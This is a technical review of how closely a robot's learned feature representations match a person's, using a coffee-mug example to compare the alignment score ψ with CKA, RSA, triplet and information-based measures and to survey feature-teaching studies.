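In the coffee task, tilt, closeness to the laptop and height each have a weight of −1, so ‖w‖ is √3, or about 1.73. If the translated features differ from the person's by a vector of length 0.1, the robot's reward is off by at most about 0.17.

The robot that represents only x₁ has a much larger error. Suppose the person cares equally about both features, so w = (1, 1). An upright mug that is clear of the laptop has a true reward of 2, and an upright mug above the laptop has a true reward of 0. The robot gives both a reward of 1, so it can't rank one above the other. Its error is 1 in each case, and the bound is about 1.41. For a person who didn't mind the laptop, with w = (1, 0), the same robot would make no reward error, although the bound would still be 1. The bound covers the worst case among all weights of a given length, which is useful when the same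 representation has to serve tasks or preferences that nobody has specified yet.

Reward errors add up over a path. If the reward is off by at most δ at each of T steps, the robot can overrate its own plan by up to Tδ and underrate the plan the person would have preferred by the same amount. A robot that picks the best plan under its own reward therefore loses at most 2Tδ of true reward. With the coffee weights, a translation error of length 0.01 per step and a path of 50 steps, it can lose at most about 1.73. The detour (−2) beat the straight path over the laptop (−4) by 2, so the robot would be sure to take the detour. For a path of 100 steps, the limit rises to about 3.46, which is more than 2, so the detour is no longer guaranteed.

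*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the same inequality to compare whole policies. The method measures the average total of each feature that a policy produces, with later steps counting for less. If the vector of the robot's totals is within a distance ε of the expert's, the robot's performance is also within ε of the expert's for any true reward weights whose absolute values add up to no more than 1. The robot therefore doesn't need to recover those weights correctly. Abbeel and Ng also consider a true reward that includes a part the robot's features don't capture. The robot's performance then falls below the expert's by an amount at most proportional to the largest size of that part in any state. Combined with the bound above, this means that a recovery error that is small in every state does limited damage.

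These guarantees assume that the robot finds a good reward among those it can express. In the kitchen where the laptop always sits at the table's edge, a robot with separate features for the laptop and the edge has zero recovery error. It could still learn a reward that depends only on the edge, because that reward also fits the data. Maximising ψ lets the robot express a good reward, but the robot still needs informative data to find it.

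The derivation also assumes that the person's reward is linear in φ_H. If it is some other function of φ_H, a similar bound holds as long as the reward changes no faster than a fixed rate L as the features change, with L replacing ‖w‖. But the robot would have to learn that function of the translated features, and a weighted sum might not represent it accurately.

Abbeel and Ng's analysis also supports penalizing dimensions. They prove that, with k features, a number of demonstrations proportional to k·log(2k/p) is sufficient, where p is the acceptable chance of failure. When p is 5%, going from 2 features to 100 multiplies this number by about 95. A robot may well learn from fewer demonstrations than this. Still, the growth is close to linear in k, so a fixed penalty per dimension reasonably approximates the extra demonstrations that irrelevant features require.

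### The smallest representation that works

The formula also sets a minimum size for a representation with no recovery error. Make a table H with one row for each state and one column for each of the person's features, and a similar table R for the robot's. Zero error means that RF = H, so every column of H is a weighted sum of the columns of R. If R has d columns, no more than d of their weighted sums can be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The robot therefore needs at least as many dimensions as the person has linearly independent features:

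dim(Φ_R) ≥ rank(H)

The best score that a representation with no error can reach is −λ times that number. In the coffee task, tilt, distance to the laptop and height are independent, so the robot needs at least three dimensions. If the table's height varied and the person also thought about the mug's height above the floor, the robot would need a fourth. Representing the table's height would not require another dimension, because it is the difference between the mug's height above the floor and its height above the table.

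Whether two features are independent depends on which states the sum includes. In the old kitchen, the mug is near the laptop exactly when it is near the table's edge, so the two features have identical columns and one number is enough to recover both. If engineers calculated ψ from that kitchen alone with λ = 0.1, a representation that merged the two features would score −0.1, higher than the −0.2 for one that kept them separate. Adding the new kitchen, where the laptop sits in the middle of the table, makes the columns different and reverses the ranking. The definition avoids this error only because it sums over every state, which no experiment can do.

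### Solving the problem in practice

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical way to solve their optimisation problem. A solver would have to search through every possible φ_R and add up errors over every sequence of states. It would also need the values of φ_H, which nobody can observe directly.

The paper defends the formula as a common standard that researchers can use to identify what existing methods lack and to judge how closely new ones approximate the full problem. The formula also connects robotics with other parts of machine learning. The dimension penalty, for instance, has a similar aim to information bottleneck methods, which compress a representation while keeping what is useful for a task. These seem like fair points about the definition's usefulness, but the paper doesn't train a robot by maximising ψ.

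Researchers can calculate the score when they choose φ_H themselves. Bobu and colleagues did this with data from two of their earlier studies. The "human" representation had one to three known features in one study and four in the other. This tests a learning method cleanly, but it leaves out the problem of finding out what a real person cares about.

Later work on the same problem doesn't necessarily optimise ψ. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* looks for the features and weights that best explain what the user has said and demonstrated. It alternates between revising the features with a language model after each correction and re-estimating the weights from demonstrations. The paper evaluates the result by scoring the robot's behaviour from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. This avoids measuring φ_H, but the experiments still need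 a known true reward to rank the paths.

### More structure, more human effort

Without a direct solution, designers limit the search by choosing a type of representation in advance. Bobu and colleagues review over 100 papers on this basis. Their main claim is that better-structured representations give better alignment, and therefore better performance, but always at the cost of more human effort. The type of representation determines what people spend that effort on:

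| Representation | Is it complete? | Size | Main human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Yes, if the sensors pick up what matters | Very large | Providing large, varied sets of task data |
| Feature set | Only if someone supplies every relevant feature | Grows with the number of features | Listing or teaching features |
| Embedding trained on proxy tasks | May capture the wrong things | Small, set by the designer | Designing good proxy tasks |
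| Embedding trained with human supervision | More likely to capture what matters | Small, set by the designer | Giving feedback about the representation |
| Graph of objects and relations | Only if someone supplies every relevant part | Relations can grow with the square of the number of objects | Building and maintaining the graph |

By this account, people still have to specify what matters when a robot learns from raw observations. The designer doesn't have to list features, but people may have to give thousands of demonstrations for each task for the robot to work well in varied conditions.

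The evidence for better alignment is suggestive but limited. Bobu and colleagues found three studies that measured something close to recovery error, each of which shared at least one author with their paper. In one, Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2022) found that an embedding trained on a mixture of human task data and proxy tasks was up to 60% better aligned than raw observations. None of the three studies included graphs. Bobu and colleagues describe them as case studies, and the studies' metrics differ somewhat from ψ.

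The results also indicate that the claim holds only if the structure is correct. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, well-taught feature sets had about a third of the alignment error of raw observations, but noisy features had about as much error as raw observations. In the remaining study, embeddings trained with human supervision usually came closest to the known features, but they scored poorly when people had provided too little data.

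## What does this definition miss, and what are the alternatives?

Small cases worked by hand reveal four weaknesses in the alignment score ψ. Each has a reasonable answer, though the answer is often to change the formula. Alternative definitions of alignment include some of these changes but have their own problems.

### Which states count

As before, x₁ is +1 when the mug is upright and −1 when it is tipped, and x₂ is +1 when the mug is clear of the laptop and −1 when it is above it. Suppose the robot can't detect laptops but can detect a blue desk mat, and has a feature s (+1 when the mug is clear of the mat, −1 when it is above it). In the office where the person teaches the robot, the laptop always sits on the mat, so s = x₂ in all four states. The representation (x₁, s) therefore has no recovery error and scores −0.2 at λ = 0.1, as high as the person's own features.

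If we add four states from a second office, where the mug is always above either the laptop or the mat but never both (so s = −x₂), the two relationships cancel out across the eight states. The best linear map ignores s and predicts 0 for x₂. That prediction is off by 1 every time, and the score drops to −8.2.

ψ can be defended on the grounds that it is a sum over all states, and −0.2 was only a bad estimate of that sum. But the easiest sample to collect comes from the first office.

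A plain sum also depends on how many states there are. The representation x₁ alone scores −4.1 over four states, but if engineers record each state 100 times, it scores −400.1 with no change to the robot. Taking an average instead would fix this but would make rare dangers easy to ignore. Suppose a feature is 1 when a child is within reach, which happens in one state out of 1,000, and 0 otherwise. If nothing else in φ_R predicts it, leaving it out adds 1 to the summed error, which is more than λ, so including it improves the score. But leaving it out adds only 0.001 to the average error, which is less than λ, so an averaged score would be higher without it. Somebody therefore has to decide how much rare, dangerous states should count.

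Small samples can also make a poor representation look perfect. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove that some similarity measures can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent entries as there are examples. This holds for any measure unaffected by invertible linear changes to a representation, including recovery error. A camera image of 49,152 numbers, tested on 10,000 scenes, would therefore generally have a recovery error of zero, even if the "human" values were random. The usual remedy is to fit F on some scenes and measure the error on others. This would reveal the camera image's flaw, but not the desk mat's if all the scenes came from the first office.

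### Units of measurement

The recovery error also depends on the units of the person's features. Switching from radians to degrees multiplies the number for tilt by about 57.3, and so its squared error by about 3,283. The robot that maximises ψ might then represent tilt very precisely and the laptop less well.

Bobu and colleagues write that they chose squared distance for exposition and that other measures may work too. One candidate is the normalised regression score that Kornblith and colleagues describe:

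R² = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

X is a table of the person's features, with one row per scene and the average of each column subtracted. Y is the same table for the robot's features, and B serves the same purpose as F. The double bars with the small 2 again mean the sum of the squared entries. R² is the share of the variation in the person's features that the robot can reproduce, so doubling every number in X doesn't change R².

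Changing the units of a single feature still changes the R². Suppose tilt has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians, distance to the laptop has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the two are uncorrelated. A robot that recovers tilt perfectly but has no information about the laptop gets an R² of 50%. If tilt is measured in degrees, the same robot gets 99.97%.

Dividing each feature by its own standard deviation removes the dependence on units but treats all features as equally important. Multiplying each feature's error by that feature's weight in the person's reward would be better in principle. If tilt is measured in degrees instead of radians, its error is 57.3 times larger and its weight is 57.3 times smaller, so the product is the same. But those weights aren't known in advance, because reward learning is used to estimate them.

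The robot's own units have the opposite problem: they don't affect the recovery error at all. The representation (x₁, 0.01·x₂) scores −0.2, because F can multiply the second entry by 100. A learner that favours small weights would have difficulty learning such a large weight. If it minimised the squared error over the four states plus 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights, it would recover x₁ at 99.8% of its true size and x₂ at about 4%.

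Kornblith and colleagues argue that scale matters in neural networks for a similar reason. Gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its weights in small steps, learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a network's internal values. This rescaling is an invertible linear change, but it alters how the network behaves. The linear map in ψ is supposed to capture how easily a robot can recover φ_H, so ignoring scale is a fairly serious gap.

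### Harmless and harmful extras

Suppose a robot has the person's two features and a third, which could be either the constant brightness of a ceiling lamp or the desk mat. The score is −0.3 in both cases, even though the lamp can't explain any of the person's choices, while the mat gives the learner a second explanation for everything the person did around the laptop.

The penalty does work exactly for the best possible representation. If φ_R has no recovery error and only as many entries as the person has independent features, F is a square matrix with an inverse. Every entry of φ_R is then a weighted sum of the person's features, so no entry can encode the mat. But real representations nearly always contain extra entries, and ψ measures only how many there are. It can't do much better without using the teaching data, because the mat is harmful only if it is correlated with the laptop during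 teaching.

### When the reward is enough

For a single task with a known reward, the robot doesn't need φ_H. Suppose the person's reward is x₁ + x₂. A robot that represents only this sum can rank every state correctly. But a linear map recovers each feature from the sum with an error of 2, so the representation scores −4.1, the same as one that contains only x₁ and has no information about the laptop.

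Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two representations functionally similar for a task if, once you know either one, the other adds no information about the right answer. They prove that similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on any coarser task whose answers can be worked out from the detailed task's answers. The reverse doesn't hold. Here, recovering φ_H is the detailed task and computing the reward is the coarser one, so a robot can match the reward without matching φ_H.

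The argument for φ_H is that rewards change. Suppose another user cares three times as much about keeping the mug away from the laptop, so their reward is x₁ + 3x₂. An upright mug above the laptop is worth −2 to this user, and a tipped mug away from it is worth 2. The first robot represents both cases as 0, so no amount of feedback from the new user would help it tell them apart.

A robot that stores both users' rewards can recover the features. Half the difference between the rewards is x₂, and subtracting x₂ from the first reward gives x₁. In general, a linear map can recover φ_H once the robot can express as many linearly independent rewards as the person has features. Requiring φ_H is therefore reasonable for a home robot with many jobs but excessive for a machine with only one. Having φ_H also helps with explanation, because a robot that computes only a total can't tell the user whether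 the problem was the tilt or the laptop.

### Comparing distances

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, define alignment without translating one representation into the other. They use triplets of videos. A triplet (A, B, C) belongs to the set S_φ if the representation φ places A closer to B than to C:

S_φ = {(A, B, C) : d(φ(A), φ(B)) < d(φ(A), φ(C))}

Here, d is a measure of distance. The robot's representation should make its set as similar as possible to the person's:

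min over φ_R of ℓ(S_φR, S_φH)

The function ℓ penalises differences between the two sets, for example by measuring the share of triplets on which the robot and the person disagree. A big advantage of this definition is that people can say which of two videos is more like a third without listing their features or choosing units.

This definition can give a different result from linear recovery. Let x₁ and x₂ take any value, and suppose φ_H = (x₁, x₂) and φ_R = (x₁, 10·x₂). A linear map recovers φ_H from φ_R by dividing the second entry by 10. But the person and the robot rank distances from (0, 0) differently. For the person, (0, 0.5) is 0.5 away and (1, 0) is 1 away, so the first is nearer. For the robot, they are 5 and 1 away, so the second is nearer.

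Which definition is more useful depends on how the robot uses its features. If it learns a reward that is a weighted sum of them, it can correct the factor of 10 with a smaller weight. If it scores its behaviour by the distance from a good example, as in Tian and colleagues' method, differences in x₂ will dominate differences in x₁.

Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the triplet problem can't be solved exactly, because the set of triplets is infinite and nobody has access to φ_H. They approximate it with a sample of triplets that the person ranks by preference, which changes what similarity means. With a reward of x₁ + x₂, an upright mug above the laptop and a tipped mug clear of it are equally good, so they count as similar even though they differ in both features. Triplets ranked this way mostly carry information about the reward, which may not be enough when the reward changes.

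### Similarity metrics from neuroscience and machine learning

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, also compares distances, but for every pair of scenes. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) writes it as

RSA = Spearman(D_H, D_R)

D_H lists the distance between each pair of scenes in the person's representation, and D_R does the same for the robot's. RSA is the Spearman correlation between the two lists, so it is 1 if the pairs have the same order, from most to least alike, in both. RSA does not compare the coordinates themselves or the exact distances.

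*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing neural networks, uses the centred tables X and Y from the regression score. Its linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator adds up the squared overlap between each of the robot's features and each of the person's, and the denominator scales the result so that identical representations score 1. Neither metric fits a map from one representation to the other. Both give the same score if a representation is rotated, uniformly rescaled, or has constants added to its entries.

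The table shows what the metrics give for the four states of the mug example, next to ψ with λ = 0.1.

| Robot's representation | ψ | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | −0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| (x₁ + 5, x₂ + 5) | −4.12 | 1 | 1 |
| (x₁, 10x₂) | −0.2 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| (x₁, x₁x₂) | −4.2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | −4.1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| x₁ + x₂ | −4.1 | 0 | 0.71 |

The second row shows a weakness in ψ. Adding 5 to each entry loses no information, but F has no constant term to undo the shift. Subtracting each feature's average first, as CKA does, would fix this.

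In the other rows, CKA gives almost the same score to (x₁, 10x₂), which contains everything the person cares about, and to x₁ alone, which leaves out the laptop. This is because CKA gives more weight to features that vary more. Suppose a robot has the person's two features plus 98 irrelevant ones that are independent of everything else. CKA is 0.14 if all 100 features vary equally, but 0.998 if the irrelevant ones are a tenth of the size. For the same reason, leaving out a small but important feature barely changes CKA.

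*Getting aligned on representational alignment* describes a more extreme case, in which one system uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and another does the reverse. The two systems are identical under regression but very different under RSA. If the signals are unrelated and equally strong in each neuron, linear CKA is about 0.02. Whether the systems should count as similar depends on whether you care about what information they contain or how much of their activity carries it. Both matter for a robot that still has to learn from a few answers.

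These small cases probably exaggerate how often the metrics conflict. In a study of people looking at scenes, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), results from CKA and RSA correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. But CKA gave higher alignment than RSA in one region of the visual cortex and lower in the early visual areas, which the paper attributes to CKA's sensitivity to dominant components.

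CKA scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* explains that researchers estimate the quantities in the formula in several ways, and that the choice can greatly affect the result.

### Counting information instead of dimensions

The *information bottleneck*, which the dimension penalty resembles, offers a different way to penalise extras. Applied to φ_H, it chooses the representation that minimises

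I(o_R; φ_R) − κ·I(φ_R; φ_H)

Here I denotes mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term measures how much information the robot's representation retains from its observations, and the second measures how much information it contains about the person's representation. The designer chooses κ, which sets how much irrelevant information to accept in return for relevant information.

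If the four mug states are equally likely, (x₁, x₂) contains 2 bits, all of them about φ_H. Adding the ceiling lamp adds no bits, because it is constant. The desk mat also adds none if the data come only from the first office, where it is a copy of x₂. With equal amounts of data from both offices, the mat adds one bit but no further information about φ_H. The bottleneck therefore separates the harmless lamp from the harmful mat only when the data already break the correlation between the mat and x₂.

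Mutual information also doesn't measure how easy the information is to use. The pair (x₁, x₁x₂) and the single number x₁ + 2x₂ each contain the same 2 bits as the person's features, so both get the same score as the features themselves. The linear map in ψ was meant to distinguish them. Mutual information is also hard to estimate for high-dimensional data such as camera images.

Almudévar and Ortega's paper builds on *usable information*, which deals with both problems by limiting who does the predicting:

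I_V(φ_R → φ_H) = H_V(φ_H) − H_V(φ_H | φ_R)

V is a family of predictors, such as all linear ones. H_V(φ_H) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can achieve without seeing the robot's representation, and H_V(φ_H | φ_R) is the lowest it can achieve with it. For linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed size, the loss is half the squared error plus a constant, so usable information is another way to express the recovery error averaged over states.

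Almudévar and Ortega conclude that similarity is relative to the capacity of the predictor, so (x₁, x₁x₂) matches φ_H only for a predictor that can multiply. They also find in experiments that CKA and RSA act as estimates of usable information under particular constraints. On this view, no single measure of alignment is correct for all robots. The family V should match the model that will learn from the representation, which could be a weighted sum for one robot and a large network for another.

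### Recent doubts about the metrics

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested whether similar scores mean similar networks. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and gave some of them an extra objective that pushed individual units to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The average RSA was 0.958 between ordinary networks and 0.961 between ordinary and specialised ones, and CKA was 0.976 for both comparisons. But a measure of how the units were organised fell from 0.958 to 0.502.

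The networks also behaved differently on heavily blurred digits, where the ordinary ones averaged 31.8% accuracy and the specialised ones 28.2%. The gap is small and comes from a simple task with 20 networks of each kind. Still, a robot's camera lens can get smudged, so a measure that can't detect such differences on clean images has a practical limitation. How the units are organised matters less for alignment, since a robot can represent the distance to a laptop with one unit or hundreds.

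In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons was enough to bring all the metrics close to their maximum. A high score can therefore reflect only a small part of a system. Bertram and colleagues still consider the metrics informative about what can be read out of a system for a given set of inputs. None of the metrics shows whether a robot uses that information when it acts.

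Yamins and Nayebi (2026) are more optimistic. In *Contravariance Theory*, they infer that the choice of metric doesn't matter very much for hard tasks. They compare two networks with similar layered designs that solve the same task. If the task is hard enough and neither network has more units than it needs, a linear match (with a constant allowed) between two neighbouring layers forces the individual units of the earlier layer to match as well. This is because hard tasks have few minimal solutions, so any two must be alike.

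This mathematical result depends on strong conditions that robots learning from people don't obviously meet. Carrying a mug is a narrow task, robot networks usually have plenty of spare units, and a person's brain is not the kind of network the theorems cover. For one of the two standard types of unit in the paper, matching units may also differ in scale. The representation (x₁, 10x₂) would then count as a perfect match with the person's, even though the two differ in which situations count as alike.

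### A common framework

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* breaks a comparison into five choices, which makes it easier to see where these definitions differ. The choices are the data, the two systems, the measurements taken from each, the embeddings inferred from those measurements, and the function that turns the embeddings into a score. For the mug robot, the data are scenes at a desk and the systems are the person and the robot. The measurements might be the person's answers to questions and the activations of the robot's network. The embeddings are then estimates of φ_H and φ_R, and the scoring function could be ψ, RSA or CKA.

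Bobu and colleagues specify the scoring function in detail but leave open how to measure the person's representation. Tian and colleagues include that measurement in their definition. The desk mat problem comes from the data, so changing the scoring function won't solve it.

The best function also depends on whether the aim is to measure, bridge or increase alignment. For measuring, the framework paper recommends symmetric functions, which give the same result whichever system comes first. RSA and CKA are symmetric, but recovery error only tests whether the robot's representation contains the person's, so extra information in the robot's doesn't increase the error. For increasing alignment by gradient descent, the function must be differentiable, meaning that small changes to the representation change the score smoothly. RSA is differentiable with an ordinary correlation but not with a rank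 correlation. The dimension count in ψ isn't differentiable either, because it only takes whole numbers.

Bridging can require far more human judgements than one robot's owner could give. The framework paper describes a 2020 study in which Hebart and colleagues collected 1.46 million judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out, and used them to derive 49 interpretable dimensions for 1,854 kinds of object. These dimensions are a good approximation to a shared φ_H for everyday objects, but the judgements covered only about 0.14% of the possible triplets.

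Muttenthaler and colleagues later used the same judgements to increase alignment. They learned a linear map that made a vision network's representation better at predicting people's choices, and they penalised maps that did more than scale all the dimensions equally. A similar penalty on F could work for robots as a compromise between ψ, which lets F stretch any feature freely, and CKA, which allows no such stretching. With a mild penalty, (x₁, 10x₂) would score slightly below the person's own features and well above x₁ alone.

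## How well do hand-built and human-taught features work?

Features that people write or teach work well when the set is complete and the teaching is careful. If either condition fails, they can lose most of their advantage over learning from raw input. The evidence comes mainly from robot arms with a handful of features and from studies with about a dozen people.

### Features that a designer writes

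Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, traditionally starts from a list of features that an engineer has written. Abbeel and Ng's method and Ziebart's both work this way. With a good list, a robot can learn from very little data. If the list has three features, the robot has only three weights to estimate, so a robot carrying a mug can learn something useful from a single push on its arm before it finishes the task.

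Leaving a feature off the list can also distort what the robot learns about the others. In the earlier mug example, the missing laptop feature turned a dislike of height into a liking for it. A more powerful reward model doesn't help. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* points out that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, even if a deep network combines them.

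Small chances of omission also add up. Suppose a designer has a 90% chance of anticipating each of a user's concerns, independently of the others. The chance of anticipating all of them is 73% for three concerns and 35% for ten.

Some researchers tried to extract the features from the demonstrations instead. Vernaza and Bagnell (2012) used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, but these aren't necessarily the ones people care about. Levine and colleagues (2010) built features by joining simpler ones with logical rules, and Ratliff and colleagues (2007) used regression trees. Both methods still needed an engineer to supply the simpler features.

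### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu and colleagues have the person teach the robot a missing feature when a test shows that its existing features don't explain a correction well. The person gives *feature traces* instead of labelling individual states with numbers, because the robot would need a lot of labels and people are unreliable at putting exact numbers on their preferences. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop, where the feature is highest, and guides it outwards until the distance feels comfortable. The robot records the states along the way. The feature's value should never rise during the movement.

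One trace provides many comparisons, because every earlier state should have at least as high a value as every later one. A trace of m states contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs. In the 2022 experiments, traces averaged 31 states, which gives 465 pairs per trace and 4,650 for ten traces. The person provides all the pairs in a trace with a single movement, but 465 such pairs contain less information than 465 separate answers would, since the 30 pairs of neighbouring states imply all the others.

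A small neural network with two layers of 64 units then learns the feature. It takes the state s as input and outputs one number, φ(s). The Bradley-Terry formula, with feature values in place of rewards, gives the probability P that the first of two states ranks above the second. When the first state came earlier in a trace, the penalty is −log P. This penalty is 0.13 if the network's value for the earlier state is 2 higher than for the later one, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty.

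The order within each trace doesn't determine the feature. The network could assign values from 10 down to 8 along one trace and from 3 down to 1 along another, with every pair within each trace in the right order. It would then give the end of the first trace, well away from the laptop, a higher value than the start of the second, directly above the laptop. The method therefore assumes by default that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. It pairs starts with starts and ends with ends, and penalises the network when P differs from 0.5 for these pairs. Ten traces add 45 pairs of each kind. For more complicated features, the person can tell the robot that a trace begins at, say, 50% of the maximum.

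Even so, the comparisons give little information about the spacing between feature values. For example, closeness and its square rank all states in the same order, but no linear map turns one into the other. A taught feature could therefore rank every state correctly and still have some recovery error.

### Adding the feature to the reward

The robot rescales the new feature and adds it to its list with a weight of zero. It then goes back to the push that it couldn't explain. If τ is the path the robot had planned and τ_H is the path that the push implies, the update is

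θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ))

where α is a step size. (The papers have a minus sign here, which fits weights that act as costs.) Suppose α is 0.1 and the push reduces total closeness to the laptop from 3 to 0. The weight on closeness becomes 0 + 0.1 × (0 − 3) = −0.3, and the robot plans a new path that stays further away. It changes only the weight of the feature that the push affected most, because earlier research found that people correct one feature at a time more easily.

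The 2022 paper extends the method to a robot that starts with no features. The person teaches each feature through traces, then gives one to three demonstrations of how to trade the features off. The argument for teaching features separately is that demonstrations alone would have to convey both what matters and how much. Demonstrations also stay close to good paths, so they rarely show the robot the space directly above the laptop, where the traces begin.

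### Tests with experts and novices

People familiar with the method taught six features to a real seven-jointed arm. The researchers compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 states across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to teach distance to the table and closeness to a laptop. A feature for passing over or between two objects was harder to learn, and the network learned only its general shape.

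The robot's task was easier because it received the objects' positions directly instead of having to find them in camera images. The network also had trouble learning from positions and orientations together, because of spurious correlations among the inputs, so the researchers gave it only one or the other. An ordinary user might not know which to leave out.

The main baseline was a deep version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learns the reward from demonstrations and raw coordinates. The robot already had two features, one of them irrelevant to the true reward, and lacked a third. The deep method could also use the two known features, and its demonstrations averaged 61 states, about twice the length of a trace. Even so, the rewards built on taught features were closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested and produced better paths.

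In the user study, 12 people used a mouse to drag a simulated arm, because the pandemic ruled out sessions with the real one. All had technical backgrounds, and 11 were men. After practising, each gave ten traces for each of three features: distance to the table, closeness to a laptop and closeness to a person. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to those of an untrained network. The gap between novices and experts wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.096), but a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

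How much these features helped depended on how many of them the reward had to combine:

| What people taught | Teacher | Reward compared with the deep method's |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Expert | More accurate |
| One missing feature | Novice, in simulation | More accurate |
| Every feature | Expert | More accurate for two or three features; similar for one, given enough data |
| Every feature | Novice, in simulation | No reliable difference |

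The last row is discouraging for a robot that has to learn everything from its owner. But it may understate how well such a robot would do, because the deep method learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm, while the novices used a mouse.

The earlier figure that well-taught features had about a third of the alignment error of raw input comes from these data. When Bobu and colleagues re-plotted the data using ψ for their 2024 survey, the advantage again shrank when many of the features were noisy. They attribute the noise to both the simulator and inexperienced teachers. The dimension penalty hardly affects the comparison, since at λ = 0.0001 it is 0.0027 for 27 raw coordinates and 0.0003 for three features.

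These data measure error in the learned reward, so the result is better evidence about rewards than about φ_H. The "raw input" was 27 coordinates, and the gap could be quite different for camera images.

The researchers told participants which feature to teach. At home, the owner would have to work out which feature was missing, and might struggle to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (2025) offers a simpler procedure, in which the user steps in when the robot makes a mistake and the robot learns a feature that explains the failure. In a 48-participant experiment on household tasks, features learned this way improved the robot's performance and people's ratings of workload and usability.

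### From object positions to camera data

Feature traces work in 27 dimensions, but a depth camera produces a cloud of thousands of points. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (Bobu, Paxton et al., 2021) uses a simulator to handle this larger input. A person labels whether simulated scenes show a concept, such as a mug being upright or near a can. A small network learns the concept from the objects' exact positions and sizes, which the simulator provides. That network then labels 80,000 more scenes, and a larger network learns from these labels to recognise the concept in point clouds alone.

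For most of the nine concepts tested, accuracy reached at least 80% after 500 labels, which an expert could give in about ten minutes. A network trained directly on the labelled point clouds did no better than chance on the six concepts that depended on an object's shape or orientation, such as being in front of the object. The labels came from a program, not from people. The method tolerated random errors in up to about 10% of the labels, but people's mistakes may be less random.

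### Features that depend on context

A fixed feature can also be too broad, like the earlier laptop feature that didn't depend on whether the cup was closed. Adding another feature may not fix this. Let *c* be 1 when the mug is close to the laptop and *f* be 1 when it is full, with each 0 otherwise. The person cares only about the product *cf*, which is 1 only when a full mug is close to the laptop. A robot with both *c* and *f* has all the information, but the best linear map over the four states is (*c* + *f*)/3. This gives 2/3 for a full mug near the laptop, where the correct value is 1, and 1/3 for an empty mug near the laptop or a full mug far away, where the correct value is 0. The recovery error is 1/3, whereas a single feature equal to *cf* would have none.

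*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025), a preprint since retitled *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*, proposes using comparisons to learn *calibrated features*. Each is a small network that takes an existing feature and the full state, and outputs a value adjusted for context. To train it, the robot shows the person two states and asks which one better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the laptop. The person can also answer that the two are equal, for example when the stove is off in both states and the robot's distance from it makes no difference. The robot then learns a reward as a weighted sum of the calibrated features, so a user with different priorities can change the weights without teaching the effects of context again.

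In three simulated tabletop tasks, the researchers compared calibrated features with networks that learned a shared representation from preferences about whole tasks. Both approaches learned their representations from 100 queries when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected three. With 5 to 10 further comparisons to learn a new reward, calibrated features were up to 15% more accurate, and they needed a tenth as many of these comparisons to match the other networks. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features.

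These tests favoured the method somewhat. The simulated users' rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, the form the method assumes. When context affected only one feature, that feature was also specified in advance, so the method could use all 100 queries on it.

The researchers also had 12 people aged 22 to 65 each answer 100 queries for each of two features. The participants rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the originals, even after 25 queries, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100. Their preferences varied considerably. Six people shared one general view of how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and the other six described five variations on it, so a single rule written by a designer would have been wrong for many of them.

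In simulation, the method sometimes failed to learn that a feature was irrelevant when the stove was off or the cup was empty, which are the cases that motivated it. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to random sampling, which can leave too few queries in important regions of a continuous state space. They didn't see this failure in the user study, where each context had only a few possible values. The method also needs a readable set of features to start from, so it can refine an existing laptop feature but can't discover that one is missing.

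### Graphs of objects, tasks and causes

Unlike a feature set, a *knowledge graph* records how its entries relate to one another, through facts such as "the mug contains coffee" and "coffee damages laptops". These facts can help a robot interpret a vague request like "put it somewhere safe". The graph also makes the robot easier to inspect. For example, an engineer can delete the link between coffee and laptops and see whether the planned path changes.

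A *hierarchical task network* breaks a job into smaller ones. "Serve coffee" might divide into grasping the mug, carrying it and putting it down, and each of these into simpler movements. A person can read the plan from top to bottom, and the robot can plan quickly. But if the gripper can't hold the mug's handle and nobody has included another grasp, the network may lack the information the robot needs to recover. Some methods learn the hierarchy from data, though most still rely on basic actions that people have specified.

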